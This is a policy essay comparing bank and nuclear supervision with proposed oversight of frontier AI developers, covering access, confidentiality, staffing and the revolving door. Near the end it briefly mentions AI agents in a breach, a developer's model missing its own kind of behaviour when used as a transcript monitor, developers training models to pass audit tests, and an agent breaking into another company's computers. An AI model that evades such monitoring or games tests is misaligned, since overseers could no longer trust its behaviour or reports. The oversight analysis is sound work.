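The Commission could also have acted before anyone found the hole. In August 2001, after other plants discovered cracked nozzles, it asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next scheduled shutdown, in the spring. Commission staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February.

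The Commission's inspector general found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision. The agency had apparently adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem". The Commission's chairman rejected the criticism. Officials didn't know at the time that the lid had a hole in it, but they suspected cracks. Only an inspection could show whether there were any, so the agency could not get proof while it let the plant run without one.

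### Measuring nuclear inspection

The evidence that nuclear inspections make plants safer is weaker than the evidence for bank examination. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer between the 1980s and the 2000s, but resident inspectors probably weren't the only reason. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry also created a private organisation that sends experts from one company to review another's plants. Both kinds of review began at about the same time and cover every plant, so researchers can't compare plants that had only one of them.

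Researchers have found inconsistency among nuclear inspectors, as they have among bank examiners. In a 1989 paper, the economist Jonathan Feinstein studied over 1,000 inspections at 17 American nuclear plants and estimated that inspectors missed many violations and that some caught more than others. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional offices recorded very different numbers of minor findings per reactor. Some regions may have had worse plants, but the Commission hadn't determined how much of the difference came from its inspectors.

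### Making examiners decide

Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant already had access to the sites and broad rights to information. They misread some of that information, but their more consistent weakness was in acting on what they found. Washington Mutual's examiners had the same problem and repeated their criticisms for years while the bank promised to improve.

An AI law could make it harder for officials to delay enforcement. Suppose examiners in the invented case find the empty test log on 15 April and give the developer until 1 May to run the test. If the developer misses that deadline, the law could automatically suspend internal use of the model unless a senior official signs a written exception and takes responsibility for it.

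Banking already has automatic rules of this kind. Since 1991, American law has imposed tighter restrictions on banks as their capital falls below set levels. The rules didn't help at Silicon Valley Bank, because its reported capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. Automatic rules for AI would have a similar weakness. It is easy to define when a developer has skipped a required test, but a developer might pass the test by changing how it scores the results, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions about deposits.

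Legislators could also decide whether the regulator or the developer has the burden of proof. At Davis-Besse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted as if it needed proof of danger to close the plant early. An AI law could instead require the developer to show that its safeguards work before it uses a dangerous model. This would sometimes delay safe models. If examiners stopped ten models and only one had a serious fault, nine delays would have been unnecessary. That could be reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic, but much less so for a minor lapse in paperwork.

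Speed matters even more in AI than in banking, because a frontier developer can replace its best model in less time than the Federal Reserve spent drafting one agreement. Silicon Valley Bank's new examination team took until August 2022 to reach full strength, 14 months after the bank formally came under its supervision. In that time, the bank's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion. The new examiners also took the bank's old grade as their starting assumption. Examiners of AI developers shouldn't start by assuming that a new model deserves the good grade its predecessor got.

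Hiring private auditors wouldn't remove this problem, because under most proposals an official would still have to act on their reports. An agency that hesitates to act on its own examiners' findings would probably hesitate to act on an auditor's too.

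## What examiners and auditors may see, and what firms tell them

A government examiner's right to see a company's records comes from a statute, while a private auditor's usually comes from a contract with the company. A bank can't refuse its examiners a document because it dislikes their questions, and it can't decide when their visit ends. A company that invites a reviewer in can negotiate which documents the reviewer sees and how long the review lasts.

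American bank regulators maintain that their authority to examine a bank lets them demand even its confidential communications with its lawyers. A legal memorandum, *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, disputes this. The question would matter for AI developers too, because lawyers often help to interpret a vague policy. If the manager in the invented case had asked a company lawyer whether the framework's ban on internal use covered writing training code, an examiner with the powers that bank regulators claim could demand to see the answer.

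An auditor could only ask for a company's legal advice, and the company would have a good reason to refuse, since sharing the advice with outsiders can end its protection in lawsuits. Most courts apply the same rule when a company shares legal advice with the government, according to K&L Gates. Congress made an exception for material that banks give their regulators, and an AI supervision law would need one as well.

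A private audit mandate adds a legal duty to cooperate, as the access clause in Illinois does, but the developer and auditor still settle many details by contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one, a tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Another treats the tester's own results and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published reports after such a review.

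Under one excerpt, the recipient of confidential information may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A contract like this therefore wouldn't prevent a legislature from making auditors send their full reports to a regulator. Without such a law, the developer can veto what auditors show anyone else.

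### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the voluntary review that followed the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

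The choice of data mattered at least as much as the length of the visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts of the AI agents' work for the investigators. For the third, it provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, they would have had to rely on the partial sample it had chosen.

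OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing it too.

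METR was free to publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR stated publicly that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. An audit law could copy this useful safeguard. Illinois instead has the developer explain its own redactions.

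METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for analysing the data. But it acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in after future incidents. It says this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Changing who pays an auditor wouldn't solve this problem, but a legal right of access would, because the reviewer could come back whether or not the company liked the last report.

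Tests of new models can last longer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the longest continuous access that developers reported giving an outside evaluator before a release was over three weeks in one case and over two weeks in another. Both are still far shorter than a second-level audit, which takes months.

### The records a reviewer would need

Checking whether a developer manages risk well requires several kinds of evidence, and most of them could do harm if they leaked.

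| Record | What a reviewer could learn | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk assessments and test results | Whether the company knew about a danger before it acted | Reveal which dangerous tasks a model can perform |
| Logs of internal use | Who used an unreleased model, when and for what | Expose research plans and employees' work |
| Decision records, such as meeting notes and approvals | Who accepted a risk, and on what evidence | Embarrass executives and help people suing the company |
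| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedure | Expose employees to retaliation |
| Security details | Whether thieves could steal the model's weights | Help the thieves |
| Records of computing use | Whether the company has trained a model it didn't disclose | Show competitors what it is building |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how sensitive these kinds of information are. Organisation charts and board policies carry little security risk, so a developer has hardly any reason to withhold them. Descriptions of how its safeguards work are riskier, because an attacker could use them to plan a way around the safeguards. Model weights, system logs and infrastructure details are the most dangerous to share, but without them an auditor can't offer much assurance about the models themselves.

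Reviewers can sometimes do useful work without the most sensitive material. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested whether someone could retrain them to be dangerous. Few outsiders had the computing resources to repeat the experiments, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review its methods and results. It changed some of the experiments in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Reviewers can identify a badly designed test this way, but they have to trust that the company reported its methods and results accurately.

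The information reviewers need also depends on what they do with it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers tell only government about planned training runs and how they build their models. Developers would report safety test results, accidents and near misses to government, independent experts and other developers that share their own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is hard to draw, because a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable.

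An audit firm that held several developers' secrets would attract hackers just as a government agency would, so both have reason to leave the material at the developers' offices. In July 2026, American bank regulators adopted this approach for their most sensitive examinations (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). Examiners can read highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems, as long as they have access to it throughout the examination. The agencies also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a significant breach of its supervisory information, unless the law prevents it.

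Brundage and colleagues suggest similar methods for AI audits, such as supervised computers and separate teams that each see only part of the company's operations. They also want the auditor's tests hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems.

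Companies can also use security as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses without a good reason, and that an independent body settle disputes quickly. For example, if a developer refused without a good reason to show an auditor its test log, the auditor would report that the developer had probably skipped the test.

### Who owns an examiner's findings

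In American banking, confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, letters from supervisors and enforcement files. Under the rules described by the OCC (2026), this information belongs to the agency, even when the bank holds a copy. A bank generally needs permission to show it to outsiders, including a company it hopes to merge with. Unauthorised disclosure may also be a crime under these rules.

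In August 2026, the OCC proposed relaxing these rules, which it said put too much weight on confidentiality. It argued that the rules make it hard for the public to hold the agency accountable, and that banks have become reluctant even to ask for permission to share information. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had proposed similar changes in June.

The FDIC and OCC proposals would mainly benefit banks. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) lists six kinds of recipients with whom national banks could share findings without approval, such as affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners. The public would have to wait 25 years, so an examiner's 2026 letter about an AI model could become public in 2051, when hardly anyone would still be using the model.

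The OCC proposes to own only the copies of documents that it holds, so a business plan could be confidential in the OCC's files but not in the bank's. A similar rule would be very useful in an AI law. Without one, a developer could claim that an embarrassing test result had become a government secret because an examiner had asked for it. Simpson Thacher doubts that the OCC's proposed line is clear enough for internal documents that discuss regulatory problems. An AI law could avoid some of this confusion by stating that developers may still publish their own records and that employees may still report wrongdoing.

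The OCC would also let trade associations and non-profit organisations collect banks' findings and publish them in anonymised form. This would work badly with only five AI developers. If a report showed that one had failed a security examination, the four that passed would want to tell their customers, and everyone could then identify the fifth.

### Does secrecy produce candour?

The OCC still thinks supervision needs a good deal of secrecy. A bank that expects its admissions to become public will admit less, and examiners may soften their criticism if publishing it could frighten customers into withdrawing their money. In 1999, Representative Bill McCollum claimed that banks were already hesitating to be frank with regulators, and proposed a bill to keep examination reports out of lawsuits. It died in committee, according to Presnell's *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (I)*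 (2022).

The argument is plausible, but regulators and courts mostly assert it without measuring how much more banks reveal because of secrecy. The argument also depends on which findings stay secret. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that would cost $10 million to fix. If the public learned of the flaw, the developer would lose another $100 million in business. If the developer says nothing, examiners have a 20% chance of discovering the flaw and making the developer pay for the repair.

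| Rule | Cost of telling the examiner | Expected cost of hiding the flaw | Fine needed to make telling worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every finding | $110 million | $22 million | Over $440 million |
| Keep every finding secret | $10 million | $2 million | Over $40 million |
| Keep admissions secret, publish what the company hid | $10 million | $22 million | None |

A company loses less by admitting a flaw under complete secrecy than under complete openness, but secrecy also protects companies that get caught hiding something. In this example, without the threat of a fine, the company tells the truth only if the law treats flaws a company admits differently from flaws that are discovered. The example leaves out the damage the flaw might cause, which would give the company another reason to fix it.

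Customers may keep using a flawed product while a firm's admissions about it are kept secret, so the secrecy should have a time limit. The PCAOB, for example, keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. An AI regulator would need a much shorter deadline, because a developer may replace its model within a few months.

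Other kinds of oversight suggest that regulators can publish more than bank examiners do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its findings and still finds many problems when it inspects plants. However, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant misled it, so openness hasn't guaranteed candour either. In 2009, American regulators published stress test results for 19 large banks by name, and ten of them needed to raise a total of about $75 billion. Depositors didn't flee, but the Treasury had promised to provide any capital that the banks couldn't raise themselves, which must have reassured people.

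The fear of a bank run is a weak reason for secrecy at an AI company, because customers who leave a developer don't cause it to collapse by all demanding their money on the same day. A better reason is that disclosure could help attackers. A regulator could deal with that risk by announcing that a developer had failed to fix a serious security problem on time, without describing the problem.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The public didn't learn how many supervisory findings Silicon Valley Bank had left unresolved until after the bank failed. When findings stay secret, customers can't choose the more careful developer, investors can't demand better management, and voters can't tell whether examiners are doing their job. An AI law could reduce some of these problems by letting developers share findings with their insurers, who complain that they can't see the risks they cover.

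### Lawsuits and public-records requests

People who sue a bank often want to see what its examiners thought of it, and the bank examination privilege lets regulators object. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the modern version in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). The privilege protects "agency opinions, agency recommendations, and a bank's responses thereto", according to a court quoted in Presnell's *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (III)* (2022). The privilege doesn't cover purely factual material, and a bank can't waive it because it belongs to the regulator.

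Judges can also override the privilege. In a later case, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency can't prevent disclosure just by declaring documents confidential in its own rules. A court has to weigh several factors, including how relevant the documents are, whether other evidence is available, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* points out that this makes it hard to keep the documents secret when a bank is fighting a private lawsuit. A bank therefore can't be sure that its frank answers to an examiner will stay private, which weakens the argument that the present system encourages candour.

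Suppose the model in the invented case later damaged a hospital's computers and the hospital sued. Under rules like those for banks, the hospital could probably obtain the empty test log, because it is a factual record. The examiner's letter criticising the developer's safety culture would count as opinion, so the hospital would have to persuade a judge that it needed the letter. Courts created this privilege for bank examiners' opinions and might not extend it to AI examiners unless Congress told them to.

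A private auditor's papers have less protection. American federal law has no general privilege for accountants, and in 1984 the Supreme Court refused to keep an accounting firm's working papers from the tax authorities, partly because auditors have a duty to the public. The hospital could therefore demand an AI auditor's notes as well as its report. This would help victims prove negligence, but a developer's lawyers would probably tell staff to be careful what they say to the auditor.

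In financial auditing, Congress made documents that the PCAOB prepares or receives for an inspection privileged in civil lawsuits, but the audit firm's original papers don't become privileged just because an inspector has read them. A public body that rechecked AI audits could work under the same rule. Victims would keep their access to the original evidence, and auditors could speak more freely to their inspectors.

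Public-records law also applies differently to the two designs. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a government agency, but it doesn't cover an audit firm's files. Once the firm sends its report to an agency, people can request the agency's copy. The act exempts trade secrets and other confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

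A developer's private test results would therefore probably stay confidential. Protection for an examiner's own conclusions is less certain, because the business exemption covers information that the government obtained from someone else. A separate exemption protects bank examination reports, but it doesn't cover AI companies. If Congress creates AI examiners without deciding whether their findings should be confidential, courts may have to decide which of the examiners' letters must be released.

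### Researchers, officials and nervous employees

Leicht claims that safety staff would talk to outside evaluators but not to officials. METR's visit supports the first part of this claim, since METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming even while they were busy dealing with the incident. But OpenAI had invited METR and wanted the researchers to help. Nobody has compared how much the same employees would tell an official, so the second part is a reasonable guess based on the culture of AI companies.

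Officials can insist on interviewing a reluctant manager, and lying to a federal official about something important is a crime. These powers help officials get answers to specific questions, but are less useful for learning about a vague suspicion that an employee might mention to someone they trust.

Even when employees speak freely, outside researchers may be unable to repeat what they hear. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are evaluating, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff also have a general rule: "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." Such rules help persuade companies to share their secrets, but the public may learn little from what is shared.

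Most arguments about candour also leave out the difference between a company and its employees. Treating findings as confidential supervisory information protects the company's reputation by keeping them from the public. But an employee who reports a manager needs protection from the company, and this confidentiality doesn't provide it if the company receives a letter that makes the source obvious.

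In the invented case, only a few people would know that the safety test was missing. If an examiner or auditor spoke to the two employees and asked for that log alone the next day, they would practically identify the employees to the firm. If they asked instead for the logs of every safety test since March, they would have more to review, but they could find the gap without revealing who had pointed it out.

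## Whether governments and audit firms can find enough experts

A legal right to see a developer's test logs doesn't much help a reviewer who can't tell a good test from a bad one. Many of the people with that expertise work for the developers, and hiring them away is expensive. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and a few earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

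### What three public bodies can afford

The table compares CAISI with its British and European counterparts. It converts pounds at $1.35.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Funding covers about 28 specialists at most | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit |
| Funding | $10 million a year | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 |
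| Pay for specialists | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale | Usually £65,000 to £145,000 (about $88,000 to $196,000) | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed |
| Hiring rules | Can exceed the pay cap for some senior experts | Accepts almost all nationalities for many technical roles | EU citizens only |

CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank, estimates that a specialist on the top ordinary federal salary costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. CAISI could therefore afford 28 of them if it spent nothing on computing or support staff. (IFP puts the centre's funding for fiscal 2026 at $15 million, because it also counts half of a two-year loan.)

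The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million to carry out all its tasks in the administration's AI plan, and Representative Obernolte puts the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Those tasks include testing models, writing standards and tracking foreign AI, but not keeping teams of examiners inside companies.

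Britain's AI Security Institute pays more than the civil service normally would by adding a "technical allowance". Its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, lists a top salary of £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and £70,395 in allowance. Some specialists can therefore earn more than the director's starting pay, which is £100,000 in the institute's *Director AISI* advertisement.

Even so, the institute's technical staff grew only from about 90 in August 2025 to just over 100 in summer 2026. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). How quickly the institute grows now will show whether a lack of money was limiting its growth.

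The EU AI Office has had the most trouble hiring. In autumn 2025 it still had no head for its safety unit, recruitment took months, and at least two of its staff had left for the British institute that year. By June 2026 the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the office's other 100 or so staff do unrelated work, such as promoting AI innovation and robotics.

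The EU AI Office is recruiting another 40 contract staff, including lawyers and technology specialists, Forkast reports. That would still leave it short of what its critics want. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

### Pay caps and ways around them

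A $1 million package is about five times the top ordinary federal salary. Paying 30 specialists that much would cost $30 million a year instead of about $6 million. A levy on developers could easily cover the difference, so pay rules and politics are bigger obstacles than the total cost. Few members of Congress would want to defend paying an official more than twice the president's $400,000 salary.

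The government could avoid the pay cap in several ways. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which can pay some senior scientists more than the cap allows. A Senate bill would extend NIST's special authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). ARI suggests using the hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. Leicht suggests turning some private evaluators into federally funded research centres, which work mainly for the government but employ their own staff.

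Some people will accept less money for the work. The British institute's chief technology officer came from OpenAI and its chief scientist from Google DeepMind. CAISI recruited a former Anthropic researcher as director in 2026, but he held the post for only a few days. An agency that wants people to give up most of their income has to offer them a stable job in which they can get something done.

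### Testing models and examining decisions

Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest public record of testing. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models. The institute also found that two leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

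CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI has since stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders can't easily judge its recent work. The EU AI Office has the shortest record, because its investigative powers began only on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

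This record is little evidence of whether any of them could examine a company's decisions, which takes different skills. A tester has to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability, and may then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. An examiner compares dates across documents, notices who was missing from a meeting, and asks two managers the same question separately. Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and fraud investigators already do this work.

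In the invented case, an experienced auditor with no background in machine learning could find the empty test log. But if the log had been filled in, that auditor would need a specialist's help to judge whether the test was adequate. The shortage of experts is therefore a serious problem for adequacy reviews and a milder one for compliance reviews, where an auditor who knows nothing about AI may still not realise which logs should exist.

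### METR, Apollo Research and the accounting firms

Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to both investigate incidents and work permanently inside a company. Apollo Research does a somewhat narrower range of work, and Leicht thinks the other evaluators are far from being able to do the whole job. Lawfare's article describes Europe's pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

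Leicht doesn't want government to depend on a single organisation, however good, and thinks official recognition would help evaluators grow. Some researchers join developers because they believe they can have the most influence there. If the White House relied on METR's findings, a job at METR would look more influential too. This is plausible, but recognition would take time to attract researchers, and Leicht wants the evaluators ready within months.

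The four largest accounting firms employ well over a million people. Their auditors know how to sample records, interview staff and document a conclusion, but few could design a test of whether an AI model helps someone make a pathogen.

Accounting firms also have business ties to the developers. In 2024 PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 employees. A firm that earns money from selling or installing a developer's products could lose that income, as well as its audit fee, if it criticises the developer. METR, which relies on donations, doesn't have this problem, but it needs developers to keep giving it access.

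An accounting firm could lead an audit and hire METR or Apollo for the technical parts. That would use scarce specialists efficiently, but several competing audit firms would then rely on the same few people, so a developer that changed auditors might get the same specialists again.

### How many people each design needs

When Britain created its factory inspectorate in 1833, it had four inspectors for thousands of mills, as Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled. Frontier AI needs many inspectors for very few companies. The following invented example estimates how many, using five assumptions:

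- Five developers each produce two models a year that need testing.
- Reviewers test each model in all five of ARI's risk areas, and each test takes three specialists eight weeks.
- A yearly audit of one company's decisions takes four process examiners 20 weeks. Process examiners know how to investigate an organisation but needn't be AI researchers.
- A standing government team has 14 process examiners for each developer, who work on it all year.
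- Everyone has 40 weeks a year for reviews, after holidays, training and administration.

The tests then require 5 developers × 2 models × 5 risk areas × 3 people × 8 weeks = 1,200 weeks of work, or 30 full-time testers. The yearly audits require 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 weeks, or 10 process examiners.

| Design | Model testers | Process examiners | Officials who license and supervise auditors | Total | Of whom public employees |
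|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing government teams | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly private audits | 36 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 20 |
| ARI's second phase (government and one private verifier) | 60 | 80 | 12 | 152 | 112 |
| ARI's third phase (two private verifiers) | 71 | 22 | 12 | 105 | 25 |

The table's figures for yearly private audits are based on the assumption that officials repeat a fifth of the work to check it, which takes six testers and two process examiners. The figures for ARI's third phase use the same assumption, but also include one specialist for each risk area to judge whether the developers' frameworks are adequate, because ARI never delegates that job.

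Private audits need the fewest people overall, but only because auditors visit once a year instead of staying on site. They need slightly more testers than government supervision does, because officials have to repeat some of the tests. A private mandate therefore doesn't reduce the demand for testers, who are the scarcest experts, though most of them would work for audit firms instead of the government.

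Mandating private audits could ease the shortage of experts if audit firms can hire people whom government can't, such as foreign researchers or anyone who would refuse a civil service salary. But if METR hires five testers from CAISI, the country has no more testers than before.

The example also shows a drawback of ARI's plan to have private verifiers take on much of the work. In the plan's later phases, two separate groups test the same models. This makes the results more trustworthy but requires at least twice as many testers as either simpler design would need without rechecks.

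Thirty testers would cost $10.5 million at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, slightly more than CAISI's annual allocation. The full government team of 100 would cost $35 million, or $50 million at the nuclear regulator's hourly rate. A government could afford this. Britain already employs over 100 technical staff, although many of them do research that a regulator wouldn't need.

A private evaluator would need eight people for a year to run all the tests and a yearly audit for one developer. With 30 suitable staff, it could cover three developers and have a little time to spare. Covering even one would be a much bigger job than anything METR has done at OpenAI, where three people spent six days on site after the Hugging Face breach. Eight people working 40 weeks is almost 90 times as many working days.

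An audit like the one Illinois requires could be done with far fewer testers if it relied on the developer's own test results. Ten process examiners and a few technical advisers might be enough for all five companies. But the auditors would have to trust the developers' tests more than under the other designs.

### When releases arrive together

Average demand understates how many testers are needed in the busiest weeks. Testing one model takes 15 people eight weeks, so a group of 30 can test two models at once. If three developers finish models in the same month, one of them has to wait up to eight weeks or release its model untested. In his executive order, the president asks for a review of only 30 days. To finish in that time, all 30 testers would have to work on one model, assuming they could divide the work neatly.

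The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's policy proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. An agency could make missed deadlines less likely by testing early versions of a model, but it would have to repeat some tests when the model changed.

### Why auditors need expert officials to check them

An official who has never run a hacking test will struggle to notice when an auditor's test was too easy. This is one reason ARI would have officials keep doing some examinations themselves. They would also investigate incidents, settle disagreements between verifiers and develop tests for new dangers. These are among the hardest jobs in the system, so an agency that delegated the routine work would need fewer experts but probably better ones.

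Weapons are a special case because government holds much of the relevant knowledge. IFP expects CAISI to work with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. A private auditor would need security clearances to use classified information, and so would any official who checked its work. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that sharing classified material with evaluators may be harder than collecting it.

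### Moving between reviewer and developer

Developers, auditors and regulators all want the same skills, so people will move between them. A regulator benefits from hiring someone who used to work for a developer and knows where the company is likely to keep its records. But an examiner who hopes to join a developer may be too lenient with it.

In banking, there is only weak evidence that regulators are lenient in the hope of getting industry jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used publicly available CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. They found that more regulators left during periods of intense enforcement, perhaps because banks then valued people who understood the rules. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, we would expect fewer regulators to move to banks in those periods. The result also fits the finding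 by Agarwal and colleagues that hopes of a bank job didn't explain lenient grades.

The study also found that regulators lost more staff during economic booms, and that people with more education were staying for shorter periods. Both findings are a concern for AI regulators, which would be recruiting during a large boom and need highly educated staff.

Evidence from other fields is more worrying. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts who later joined a company they had rated inflated its ratings before they left, but didn't inflate their ratings of other companies. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found a similar pattern among US government patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

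AI reviewers may resemble credit analysts and patent examiners more than bank regulators. They would make technical judgments about a company that might soon offer them a job, with an unusually large pay rise. Private auditors would have this incentive to please the company and would also want to keep it as a client, so ARI would limit how freely both auditors and officials can take jobs at developers.

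These restrictions make recruitment harder. A specialist who could earn $1 million a year at a developer would give up about $2.4 million by spending three years at an agency on $195,200 a year. A rule against joining any developer for a year afterwards might cost the specialist roughly another $800,000, even if they found other work at the agency's salary.

The agency could limit the ban to companies that the person had examined. But with five developers and regular rotation, someone might have examined all five by the third year. Paying departing staff during the ban might be better. At $195,200 each, paying six people a year would cost about $1.2 million, a small price for attracting six candidates who would otherwise never have applied.

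### Letting AI do some of the reading

Reviewers already use AI tools. METR used OpenAI's own models to help analyse the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. AI could plausibly save the most time on reading transcripts, since a developer's internal agents can produce far more text than any team of people could check.

Suppose a reviewer has 100,000 transcripts, and each takes a person ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take 16,667 hours, or about a year for 11 people. If an AI tool flagged 2% as suspicious, people could read those in 333 hours, then spend another 167 hours reading a random 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts to see what the tool had missed. The whole job would take one person about four months.

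Reviewing only a sample leaves some uncertainty. If the sample of 1,000 contained no problems, the reviewer could be fairly confident that no more than 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts contained any. That could still be almost 300 transcripts, and a single one might show an agent breaking into another company's computers. A reviewer looking for rare events would need a larger sample or a second tool that makes different mistakes.

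Relying on the developer's model to inspect the developer is also awkward, because the model may fail to detect kinds of behaviour it engages in itself. Using a rival's model would help, but the developer may not want a competitor's system reading its transcripts. A reviewer could run an open model on its own computers, though that model would be somewhat less capable.

AI tools don't replace interviews, where an examiner can notice a manager hesitating before answering, and people still have to decide whether a safeguard is good enough. AI may also increase the work, because developers use it to build new models faster. If each developer in the example produced four models a year instead of two, testing them would take 60 people. AI tools would have to halve the time each test takes to bring the number back to 30.

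## Which design survives a change of government

An agency that hires enough experts can lose them after an election. A new administration can cut its budget, replace its leaders, give it different work or tell its examiners to be lenient with favoured companies, often without a new law. A legal duty to hire an auditor looks harder to undo, because developers pay private firms for the audits and the audits remain due under a new president.

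Events in the United States over the last two years largely confirm the fear that a new government can weaken a supervisory agency, but they give much less support to the idea that an audit requirement can survive on its own.

### CAISI under two presidents

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce (2023) announced in the same week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It was supposed to evaluate the most advanced models and develop standards for testing them. Because Congress hadn't created it by law, the next president could change it without new legislation.

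President Trump revoked Biden's AI order soon after taking office in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute's first director left in February, after securing its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). The same month, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

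The testing continued through all this. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says that a group of agencies the institute had assembled to test models for national security risks kept expanding under the institute's new name. CAISI signed agreements with three more companies in May 2026. Two sources told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

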